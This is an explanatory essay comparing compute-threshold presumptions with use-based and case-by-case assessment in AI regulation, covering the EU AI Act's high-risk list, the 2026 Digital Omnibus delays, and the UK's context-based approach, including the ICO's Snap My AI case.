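# Presuming AI risk from scale versus assessing it case by case

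## Two ways to decide which AI to regulate, and what their errors cost

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to decide which systems their rules cover. AI ranges from spam filters to large language models that write software, and no regulator has the staff to examine every system. Lawmakers have mostly tried two approaches. Some presume that a model is risky because of its scale, usually measured by the amount of computation used to train it. Others look at what a product does, such as screening job applicants, and assess how likely and how serious harm would be in that use.

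Both approaches produce two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a model, system or firm that has duties its risk does not warrant, and a *false negative* is one that escapes duties its risk does warrant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent checks on the leading AI companies, notes that people differ in which error they would rather tolerate, and that some imprecision will remain wherever the line is drawn. Comparing the approaches therefore requires knowing how often each produces each kind of error and how serious those errors are.

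### Models, systems, uses and risk

An AI *model* is the trained core of a product, a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A *system* combines a model with an interface, instructions, access to tools and usually some filters. A *use* is what a person or organisation does with the system. The same language model can be part of a homework helper, a tool that ranks job applicants and a program that searches software for security flaws. Laws often divide responsibility in a similar way, between the *provider*, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it.

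A *general-purpose AI model* can do many tasks and be built into many products. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* classifies a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 billion in damage then counts the same as a 1 in 10 chance of $100 million, because both have an expected cost of $10 million. Older industries set numerical limits on risk. US aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk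 of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable.

Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI model with anything like that confidence. Koessler and colleagues call existing estimates highly unreliable, which is the main reason lawmakers use a *proxy*, something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. They also say that AI companies that set limits on dangerous capabilities have tended to ask whether a capability could cause great harm, without considering how probable that harm is. Such limits can be too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

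### How developers count training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies.

One chip gives a sense of the quantities. NVIDIA rates its A100, a processor for AI work, at 312 trillion operations a second. A week has 604,800 seconds, so a single A100 at full speed performs

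$$3.12 \times 10^{14} \times 604{,}800 \approx 1.9 \times 10^{20}$$

operations in a week. To reach 10²⁵, the amount above which EU law presumes "systemic risk", a developer would need about 53,000 of those chip-weeks, or roughly a thousand chips for a year. In practice it would need more, because chips in a real training run fall well short of their rated speed.

Developers can estimate the total number of operations used in training in two ways, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. One method uses the number of chips, how long they ran, and at what share of full speed. The other uses the model's architecture. For an ordinary language model, the usual approximation is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore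 takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally require developers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer uses a model to write 100 practice examples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the data are open to the public. When a developer merges two models, the training compute of both counts. Safety tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, don't count because they diagnose the model without improving it. A company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes a provider in its own right once the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

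So the number is less objective than it looks, and an outsider would struggle to check some of those entries. Calculating it still takes less work than the alternatives. The number also leaves out *inference compute*, the computation a model uses when people run it. Brundage and colleagues list this among the factors that have become more important since regulators first chose to measure training.

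### Three designs behind the two approaches

A **presumption from scale** puts duties on every model above some number. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, describes a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. Compute is one possible quantity, but existing rules use others. US workplace-safety rules partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs, and the EU's Digital Services Act puts extra scrutiny on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A law could also use a model's score on a test of finding software flaws. The report says a defect of all thresholds is that they divide risks at a single point, although most risks vary continuously.

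A **presumption from a use category** puts duties on every system in a class of applications, such as hiring or credit scoring. Like a compute threshold, it relies on a generalisation, but about uses rather than models. A legislature decides in advance that hiring tools are risky, and no official assesses each product, so a modest tool that sorts CVs starts out in the same class as one that rejects applicants without any human involvement. People still tend to call such laws risk-based and to contrast them with compute thresholds. Koessler and colleagues make a related observation about the risk categories in the EU AI Act, which they decline to call risk thresholds because likelihood and severity of harm do not define them.

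True **case-by-case assessment** estimates how likely and how severe harm would be from a particular system in a particular use, and sets duties accordingly. Its rationale is that risk depends on circumstances. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes this argument about military applications. It traces weaponisation to capability, intent and the context of deployment, and predicts that any attempt to reduce these to one number will err in both directions, placing high-compute models with no route to a weapon above the threshold and some harmful systems below it.

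However, timing limits what an assessor can do. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but can test a model only once it exists and observe its effects on the public only after release. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a measure becomes available its determination time. A duty about how to handle training data cannot depend on an assessment that becomes possible a year later. Even a regulator with excellent assessors would therefore need some presumption for duties that apply this early.

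Combining the two approaches is common, and experts tend to favour it. Koessler and colleagues would use compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and capability tests as the main trigger for safety measures. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as a low-effort first screen.

### Who has to prove what

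Ordinarily, a regulator that wants to restrict a product has to show that it is dangerous. Under a *presumption of risk*, the law instead treats everything in a class as risky. Some presumptions allow a *rebuttal*, in which someone shows that a particular member of the class is not risky. The EU's compute presumption does, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) notes. Other presumptions do not. For example, where the minimum driving age is sixteen, a fifteen-year-old cannot get a licence by showing that she is a careful driver.

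Reversing the burden of proof matters most when one side holds the evidence, and in AI that is usually the developer. It knows what data went into the model, what its internal tests found and which safeguards it skipped. If the regulator bears the burden, a developer with bad test results is better off saying nothing. If the burden shifts to the developer, it remains subject to the duties when it says nothing, so a developer with good results has a reason to disclose them.

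However, the party with the evidence also has a motive to slant it. Koessler and colleagues raise this concern about legal limits on estimated risk, which would reward companies for low estimates. The problem gets worse if companies also decide whether the law covers them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York to show how this can make a rule ineffective. A presumption that shifts the burden of proof therefore still needs a trigger that outsiders can verify and someone competent to evaluate the rebuttals.

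An official can know that nobody could rebut a presumption in a given case only by examining the facts that might rebut it, and then the presumption has saved no work. In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer tentatively replied to this objection that an official can take a "peek", following the rule unless something is plainly out of the ordinary, without making a thorough inquiry. This seems right as far as it goes, but if every rebuttal set off a full safety review, a compute presumption would turn into case-by-case assessment for anyone who asked. Brundage and colleagues suggest a practical version of the peek for AI audits, which they call triaging, where technically knowledgeable regulators can grant exemptions quickly.

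### Rules, standards and the defence of generalisation

Lawyers have long debated a version of this question, the choice between rules and standards. "Do not exceed 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow gives the economic account in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He argues that rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out their content beforehand, and that standards cost more to apply, because each person who must obey one and each court that enforces it has to work out what it requires. He adds that people are more likely to comply with the law when they can find out cheaply what it requires.

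The choice therefore depends partly on how many cases there will be. Suppose a threshold costs 20 million dollars more to research and draft than a general standard, and each assessment under the standard costs 1 million more than checking a number. The threshold breaks even at the twentieth case. This makes the case for rules stronger for common products such as hiring software than for the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies build. For those models, the case is weaker still if lawmakers must keep redrafting the rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts the doubling time of training compute for leading systems at about six months, so a fixed threshold soon covers a different set of models, and each revision repeats part of the drafting cost.

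Kaplow also distinguishes when the law gets its content (before or after people act) from how detailed that content is. Arguments over AI thresholds often confuse the two. A compute threshold misclassifies models mainly because it is simple, and a legislature could write a more complicated rule that is still set in advance. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper on the role of a large AI research conference, mentions thresholds that combine compute with test results as a possible improvement. It also says that training compute can be measured reliably but may be a poor guide to risk, while statistics on how people use a model after release may track risk well but be hard to get.

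Schauer defends crude categories more directly. He argues that every rule generalises, so every rule will be wrong somewhere. A restaurant's ban on dogs, for example, excludes a well-behaved guide dog but doesn't cover bears. The ban is a rule only if staff follow it even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose. If they may set it aside in those cases, it is only a rule of thumb. He thinks accepting some bad results can be worthwhile because rules determine who holds power. In Harvard Gazette's *Schauer* (2003), a profile about his later book on profiling, he said, "Generalization disempowers individual discretion when discretion is not to be trusted."

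According to the same profile, he considers a generalisation good if the trait predicts the behaviour. Statistics show that pit bulls attack people more often than many other breeds do, so he thinks a town may reasonably ban them all, even the good-natured ones. "Capricorns are self-confident" fails the test because star signs have no connection to self-confidence. Researchers disagree about how well training compute predicts the risk from an AI model.

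He also denies that individual judgement escapes the problem. In a passage reproduced in teaching slides from Data, Responsibly, he argues that decisions that look individualised rest on generalisations from past experience far more than people appreciate. AI testing supports his argument, since an evaluator who tries 500 prompts on a model and pronounces it safe has generalised from those prompts to the millions that users will type.

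His argument about power is harder to apply here. An agency that assesses models one at a time will deal repeatedly with a few very large companies, which is a fair reason to distrust its discretion. But *The LLM Mirage* identifies a similar danger in compute-centred oversight, which relies on evidence from assets that a few firms control and gives those firms influence over which risks regulators notice. A fixed threshold restrains officials much more than it restrains whoever supplies the measurements.

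### The error-cost test

None of this settles which design to use, because all of them err. One way to compare them is to add up what each one costs society:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{duties imposed} + \text{assessments} + \text{harm from what is missed}$$

False positives enter through the duties and false negatives through the harm. The following example is invented, and its numbers describe no real market.

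Suppose there are 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. Duties cost $5 million per model and, for simplicity, prevent all the harm. An assessment costs $1 million. Training compute is a decent proxy for danger, so a compute threshold covers 40 models, 8 of them dangerous. Assessors correctly classify 90% of dangerous models and 90% of harmless ones. If they examine all 200, they find 9 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flag 19 of the 190 harmless ones, which puts 28 models under duties. A regulator could also assess only the 40 models above the threshold. Fractional counts in the table are averages.

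| Design | Models assessed | Models under duties | Dangerous models caught | Duties plus assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale line alone | 0 | 40 | 8 | 200 million |
| Assess all 200 | 200 | 28 | 9 | 340 million |
| Scale line, then assess the 40 | 40 | 10.4 | 7.2 | 92 million |

The combined design is by far the cheapest to run, but it also misses the most, 2.8 dangerous models on average. Whether the savings are worth it depends on how much harm a missed model does. Using the line alone costs 108 million more than the combined design and catches 0.8 more dangerous models, or 135 million for each extra one. Assessing everything costs 248 million more than the combined design and catches 1.8 more, or about 138 million each. The combined design therefore has the lowest total cost if a missed model does less than 135 million of harm. Between 135 and 140 million, the line alone has the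 lowest total cost, and above 140 million, assessing everything does.

The regulator could also do nothing, which is the cheapest choice if a missed model costs less than about $13 million. At the other extreme, it could presume that all 200 models are dangerous and impose duties on every one. This would cost $1 billion but miss nothing, and it becomes the cheapest choice once a missed model costs more than $660 million. People who expect catastrophe from a single failure and people who expect ordinary product faults can therefore agree on every number in the table and still want opposite laws, because they disagree about how much a missed model would cost.

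The ranking also depends heavily on how well the proxy identifies dangerous models. Suppose the line still covers 40 models but only 4 of the dangerous ones. The combined design then costs 76 million and misses 6.4 dangerous models. The line alone costs 200 million and misses 6, and it is not the best choice at any level of harm. Assessing every model, which does not rely on the proxy, becomes better than the combined design when the harm per missed model exceeds about 49 million, down from 138 million.

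The sum leaves out some effects. Firms may train models just under the threshold, or split and relabel products to stay off a list. Brundage and colleagues worry that small startups that can't handle even a light audit might not launch, and the table omits the benefits the public would then lose.

The 90% is probably the least reliable number in the example. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much testing is needed to support a clean result, based on how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay one unnecessarily, a ratio very close to the one in this test. The higher the ratio, the more evidence a regulator should demand before accepting that a model is safe. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times worse than a delay and starts with even odds that the model is unsafe. If the harm occurs at a rate of one in a hundred,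 the paper's formula requires at least 915 test samples, which is feasible with existing practice. If the rate is one in ten thousand, it requires at least 92,097, more than existing practice can manage.

Rare, severe harms are the strongest reason for careful assessment, but they are also the harms a million-dollar assessment is most likely to miss. If accuracy in the invented example falls from 90% to 70%, assessing all 200 models catches 7 dangerous ones and costs $520 million, whereas the crude scale threshold caught 8 and cost $200 million.

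## The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that the largest general-purpose models are risky because of their scale, and that many AI products are risky because of how they are used. The second presumption affects far more companies. It depends on what a product is for, so a ten-person firm that sells hiring software can have heavier duties than a multinational that sells spam filters. Colorado's legislature chose a similar design in 2024.

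### How the Act classifies a system

Classification starts from a system's *intended purpose*, the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. General-purpose models have no single intended purpose, so lawmakers wrote separate rules for them. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways.

Annex I of the Act lists EU safety laws for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. A system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. A system that marks exams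 is high-risk, for example, but one that books classrooms isn't.

An Annex III system can still escape under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The exemption is open to systems that do one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past human decisions, without replacing the human judgement
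- do preparatory work for an assessment

A system with a use listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it *profiles* people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work.

Suppose a software company sells two products to recruiters. One ranks CVs by how well each applicant fits the job. The other converts CVs of every layout into a single template. The classification goes like this:

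1. Both products use machine learning, so both are AI systems. A script that followed fixed formatting rules would not be, and the Act would not apply to it.
2. Neither does anything that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring.
3. Neither is part of a product that Annex I covers.
4. Annex III covers systems for recruitment, in particular those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The ranking tool is plainly included. The template tool arguably is too, since recruiters run applications through it.
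5. The ranking tool evaluates each applicant, which is profiling, so it is high-risk and the exemption can't help. The template tool evaluates nobody, and the Act's recitals give turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. It is exempt.

If the company adds a "match score" to the template, the second product becomes high-risk as well.

So only the template tool's provider can rebut the presumption. The duties on the ranking tool give little protection to an employer with twelve applicants who reads every CV anyway, but the tool's provider has no way to argue that. The exemption can also cover tools that do harm. For example, a template tool that regularly garbled foreign qualifications could make people miss out on interviews without profiling anyone.

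Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasoning and register the system in a public EU database. Authorities can review the decision and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties. The profiling exception will narrow the exemption more in some cases than in others. The data-protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions mapped the institutions' potential Annex III systems and reported little profiling (EDPS, 2025), so the exemption may be available to many of those systems.

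### The duties and what they cost

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and give deployers usable instructions. It must design the system so that people can oversee it, and make it accurate, robust and secure. The provider also needs a *quality management system*, a set of written procedures for how the company designs, tests and monitors its products. Before selling the system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which it carries out itself for most Annex III uses, including hiring. After the sale, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents. Deployers have fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions and assign trained staff to oversight. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, according to the law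 firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

Estimates of the cost differ by a factor of thirty or more. The lowest comes from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment, and the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats that estimate. The higher ones draw on research for the assessment, some of it by the Brussels think tank CEPS. CEPS (2021) later complained that another think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, had misused its numbers. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a study of German startups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, includes a further figure, from Andrea Renda and colleagues.

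| Who made the estimate | Cost of compliance | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, restated by European Commission staff | At most about €10,000 per company, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification in some cases | The company already follows standard business procedures |
| CEPS | €193,000–330,000 to set up a quality management system, then €71,400 a year | The company has no such system |
| Renda and colleagues, quoted by the appliedAI Institute for Europe | €216,000–319,000 in the first year | 50 employees and one product |
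| Center for Data Innovation | Up to €400,000 | A small business with one product that needs a quality management system |

The last figure is close to CEPS's upper set-up cost plus one year of maintenance. CEPS objected that only a company starting from nothing pays that much, and that later products cost less once the procedures exist. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's study, defended counting the quality management system. Commission staff answered that most companies making AI already have one, so including it would be "misleading".

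Each side is right about some companies. A maker of medical devices has had such procedures for years, and a five-person startup probably has none. This difference affects how broad a list should be. Suppose a category covers 50 harmless tools for every harmful one. If compliance costs €10,000 per tool, the harmless tools add €500,000 for each harmful one, which is easy to justify if the harmful tool would have wrongly rejected thousands of applicants for jobs or loans. At €300,000 per tool, they add €15 million. A compute threshold avoids most of this problem because small firms rarely train very large models. A list of uses puts the highest cost per product on the firms with the fewest products.

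### How many systems the list covers

The Commission forecast in 2021 that no more than 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Nobody can yet measure how often companies misclassify their products under the final rules, because the duties don't apply until the end of 2027. The available evidence comes from two attempts by outsiders to classify real products from their descriptions.

The German initiative appliedAI, which promotes business use of AI, examined 106 systems from ten company functions, including purchasing, accounting and human resources, in *AI Act* (2023). Its reviewers used short public descriptions from a library that appliedAI had built earlier. They asked whether each system was legally AI, whether it was within the law's scope, and whether it was banned or high-risk. They applied the law's 2021 and 2022 drafts, which predate the present Article 6(3).

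The study classed 19 of the 106 systems (18%) as high-risk, 44 (42%) as low-risk, 42 (40%) as unclear and one as possibly illegal. The high-risk share could therefore be from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases are resolved. The uncertainty varied widely by business function. Nine of the ten human-resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but in accounting and finance seven of ten were unclear and none was clearly low-risk.

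Most of the difficulty in classifying systems came from a few phrases. The drafts covered systems that allocate tasks to workers, but the reviewers could not say whether a route suggestion to a lorry driver is a task. The drafts also covered systems used on behalf of law enforcement, and it was unclear whether these included a bank's legally required checks for money laundering. The phrase "safety component" was even harder to apply. A camera on a bridge that spots damage to passing trains is part of neither the train nor the railway, yet people could be hurt if it fails. A tool that detected cyberattacks on an energy organisation was high-risk under the Commission's draft but not under the Council's later text, which left out components used solely for cybersecurity.

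The 40% is the share of unclear cases, not an error rate. appliedAI acknowledges that thin descriptions caused some of the doubt, and a provider knows far more about its own product. appliedAI also reports that, in discussions with EU institutions, most of the unclear cases looked as if they could be low-risk. The sample left out medicine, policing and other specialised sectors. But doubt is harmful even when a system is low-risk, because appliedAI expects cautious companies to assume their systems are high-risk, and it had already heard from vendors whose customers avoided anything that might be high-risk.

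The newer study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe used the final Act. Its researchers collected 2,451 uses from the websites of 628 German AI startups, classified them with the help of a language model, and had legal experts review the results. They could not classify 69 startups. They found at least one high-risk use at 142 (25.4%) of the other 559, and concluded that the Commission's forecast does not apply to German startups.

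That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The Commission forecast a share of applications, and the study counted startups by their riskiest one. The startups had about 3.9 uses each. If every use had an independent 7% chance of being high-risk, the share of startups with at least one would be

$$1 - 0.93^{3.9} \approx 25\%,$$

which is what the researchers found, and 7% is well inside the Commission's range. A startup's products tend to resemble each other, so the true share of uses is probably higher than 7%, though it can't be worked out from the startup count. The researchers also ignored the Article 6(3) exemption, which would lower the number.

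The two studies show how many systems fall into a legal category and how hard the category is to apply. They did not estimate harm, so they don't show how many of the systems in the category are dangerous enough to justify the duties it imposes.

### The Digital Omnibus

The Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and the Annex I duties from 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original Annex III deadline.

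The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) argued that the standards and authorities needed for compliance weren't ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed an August 2025 deadline for *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. Many member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation in the European Parliament, considers the second delay more serious because companies can prove compliance without the standards, but the law can't work until there are authorities to enforce it.

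Commission staff estimated that going ahead without standards would cost €68–204 million a year, but the evidence for this is slim. They surveyed companies that had volunteered to comply early and received 44 responses. Asked about missing standards, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and 40% gave no figure. Staff estimated an average rise of 34%. Assuming rises of 80%, 65% and 35% for the three groups, and zero for the companies that gave no figure, gives exactly that number. Leaving those companies out would give about 57%. The percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so as few as 15 companies may have answered the question.

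The Commission had wanted the duties to start once standards or other compliance tools were available, or by a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist.

The Omnibus also changed which AI systems the high-risk rules cover. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. If a product needs outside approval only because of radio interference, its AI no longer counts as high-risk for that reason. These two changes remove some likely false positives and clear up part of the confusion that appliedAI found. The Omnibus made a larger change by moving machinery to a part of Annex I where the Act's requirements mostly don't apply directly and sector rules govern instead. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI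 Omnibus* objects that machinery law deals with physical safety, while AI in a factory may also set the pace of work and monitor the workers.

The Commission also proposed that providers who claim the Article 6(3) exemption should no longer have to register. Its staff assumed that at most 20% of potentially high-risk systems would qualify, and estimated that 1,485 companies would save €100 each, or €148,500 a year across the EU. That is a tiny saving for losing the only public record that a company has judged its own system exempt. Legislators kept the registration requirement but reduced the information that providers must enter.

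Guidance on classification has been slow too. The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and the Commission issued a draft on 19 May. Under the draft, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, providers are expected to describe a system's intended purpose consistently across all their materials, and to cover the different contexts if there are several. This makes it harder for a provider to market a product as a hiring tool while describing it as a document organiser in its legal documentation.

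### Whether the delay helped

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU postponed the burden without reducing it. She attributes the Act's difficulties to its design. The standards are supposed to work across sectors as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits healthcare may be nearly meaningless for policing. Few outside assessors are competent under several product laws. A startup that doesn't know which procedures apply to it may be just as unsure in 2027. She concludes that the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain", which favours companies that can afford lawyers.

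This is mostly right for a provider of hiring software. Its duties in 2027 will be nearly the same as they would have been in 2026, apart from simpler paperwork for smaller companies. The Commission's estimates also support this. Its staff expected the whole package to save €297–433 million a year, but about €223 million of that came from dropping a general duty to train staff in AI, which is unrelated to the high-risk list. Legislators softened that duty instead of dropping it.

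The delay does permanently reduce the burden in one respect, though. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the duties begin. A CV-ranking tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay outside the rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Before the deal, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that this could leave some sensitive systems permanently unsupervised. Each month of delay increases the number of such systems and gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements.

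This strengthens the case for having kept the original dates. AlgorithmWatch and its partner organisations argue that employers, police forces and welfare offices already use these systems, so the people affected go without protection during the delay. They add that reopening a law before it applies teaches companies that they can use the implementation period to weaken it. They would rather the Commission had worked on guidance, standards and enforcement.

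The case for delay is stronger for Annex I than for Annex III. A manufacturer that needs an outside assessor can't sell its product if there are no assessors. A provider of hiring software does its own assessment, and could have started risk management, logging and human oversight in August 2026, though at a somewhat higher cost and with less certainty that it had done enough.

### What the list misses

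A use that is not on the list is not classified as high-risk, however dangerous it turns out to be. Companionship is not in Annex III, for example, so a chatbot marketed as a companion does not qualify, even if many of its users are lonely teenagers. It must still tell users that it is a machine.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object. Adding a ninth area requires ordinary legislation. The Act itself took more than three years from proposal to entry into force.

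In its first review of the list, the Commission concluded on 22 May 2026 that Annex III needed no immediate change, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The review did identify a possible gap for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators closed it with a ban, which the Omnibus set to start on 2 December 2026. They could act that quickly because the Omnibus was already under negotiation. Raposo, who dislikes most of the Omnibus, praises this part as a fix for a specific, demonstrable problem. Even so, the tools were in circulation before the ban existed, and any list that lawmakers extend in response to demonstrated problems will have the same lag.

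Classifying systems by intended purpose leaves another gap. A manager can paste fifty CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five, and the chatbot then does the same job as the ranking tool, although its provider never offered it for hiring. On the usual reading of the Act, the employer has changed the system's purpose and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but the Omnibus confirms that it doesn't have to if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The duties then fall on an employer who may not know they exist and has no access to the training data or test results needed to fulfil them.

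## Regulating by context in the United Kingdom and Colorado

Britain has no list of high-risk AI uses. A manager there who pastes fifty CVs into a chatbot must obey the same equality and data-protection laws as one who reads each CV, and a regulator usually gets involved only if it suspects something has gone wrong. This is about as close as a large economy has come to judging AI case by case. Colorado passed a statute in 2024 that was closer to the EU's list and covered AI in important decisions about people, but its legislature replaced it before it took effect.

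### The 2023 white paper

In its March 2023 policy white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government chose to focus on the context in which people use AI rather than assign risk levels to whole technologies or sectors. Global Relay quotes the government's example that using a chatbot to summarise a long article carries very different risks from asking it for medical advice. A single risk level for chatbots would be too high for summarising or too low for medical advice.

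Officials also doubted that they could predict what the technology would do next, so they preferred to regulate the outcomes of using AI, according to a news report from the time, *Pro-innovation AI regulation proposal zeroes in on tech's unpredictability*. A 2022 policy paper from the culture department, DCMS, had already proposed focusing on problems with clear evidence of real risk. Under that approach, the regulator has to prove a risk rather than presume it.

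Macfarlanes' *What does a pro-innovation approach to AI mean for UK regulation* lists the five principles that the white paper asked regulators to follow:

- AI systems should work reliably and resist attack, without endangering anyone
- people should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, where it matters, how the system reaches its results
- systems should not discriminate unlawfully or otherwise treat people unfairly
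- it should be clear who answers for a system and who oversees it
- people should be able to challenge a harmful decision and get a remedy

Parliament did not turn these principles into law. Regulators apply them through powers they already have, so the same principle has different consequences in different sectors. If a company sells software that ranks job applicants, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data-protection law, can examine how the software uses applicants' data. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can act if the software discriminates. If the company adapts the software to decide which patients a doctor sees first, it may become a medical device, subject to the medicines regulator's oversight before it goes on sale. The principles don't create powers over harms that no regulator already covers. In 2023 the government said it expected to later give regulators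 a legal duty to have regard to the principles, but it has not done so.

The British approach includes some presumptions. Medical-device law, for example, sorts products into risk classes. But the government decided not to add new presumptions for AI.

### Snapchat's chatbot and the ICO

One ICO case shows how this works in practice. In April 2023, Snap opened My AI, a chatbot it had built on a language model from OpenAI, to all British users of its messaging app Snapchat, some of whom were only 13. British data-protection law requires companies to assess the risks before using personal data in ways that are likely to be high-risk for the people concerned. Snap had carried out such assessments, but the ICO doubted that they were adequate and opened an investigation in June.

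In October the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out a regulator's provisional findings and lets the company respond. The ICO said that Snap appeared to have failed to properly assess the privacy risks to several million users, including children aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to stop offering the chatbot in Britain until it had properly assessed those risks. Snap produced a more thorough assessment that satisfied the ICO. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a final notice or a fine, and called it a "warning shot" for the industry.

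The ICO investigated one chatbot, Snap's My AI, in one app with unusually young users, and made Snap fix a specific fault. Companies with harmless chatbots had nothing extra to do. But the case ended thirteen months after My AI's general release, and children could use it throughout. The investigation also concerned how Snap had assessed its own product. By then many other products also used OpenAI's model, and a fault in any of them would have needed another case.

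The lack of a fine matters too, because a system that acts afterwards has to deter companies that it never investigates. Suppose a proper assessment costs £50,000 and the ICO detects one inadequate assessment in twenty. For a company that cares only about money, doing the work properly pays off only if the fine is larger than about

$$£50{,}000 \div 0.05 = £1 \text{ million}.$$

The ICO can legally fine a company much more than that, but a fine of that size is hard to imagine for a small recruitment firm, and in the Snap case the ICO imposed none. Companies also care about their reputations, so a public investigation of a famous app is more of a deterrent than this sum suggests, though an obscure supplier of tenant-screening software has less to fear from one.

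### Models that no single regulator covers

The white paper acknowledged that large language models were unlikely to fall within any one regulator's remit, but the government thought specific rules for them would be premature. It asked the public whether measuring compute might help govern such models.

The UK government had changed its position somewhat by the following February, when DSIT, its science and technology department, published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response to the consultation. The response kept the context-based approach for most AI but examined the case for new responsibilities for developers of highly capable general-purpose systems. It suggested that training compute and capability tests could together identify those systems, and said that every country would eventually need legislation, once governments understood the risks better. Although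 the government had refused to assign risk levels to technologies, it was now considering a measure of scale for models that people use in every context.

Labour won power in July 2024 and promised to legislate for the most powerful models. More than two years later it had not introduced a bill (Heaton, 2026, *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose*). Britain relies instead on the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body with more than 100 technical specialists that tests advanced models with their developers' consent. In October 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that officials had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government to keep AISI's access to models before their release (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

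*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the British arrangements. No law entitles AISI to see a model, developers don't have to report incidents, and ministers can't halt a deployment. A regulator would be most useful when a company and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe, and the committee says that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action in that case.

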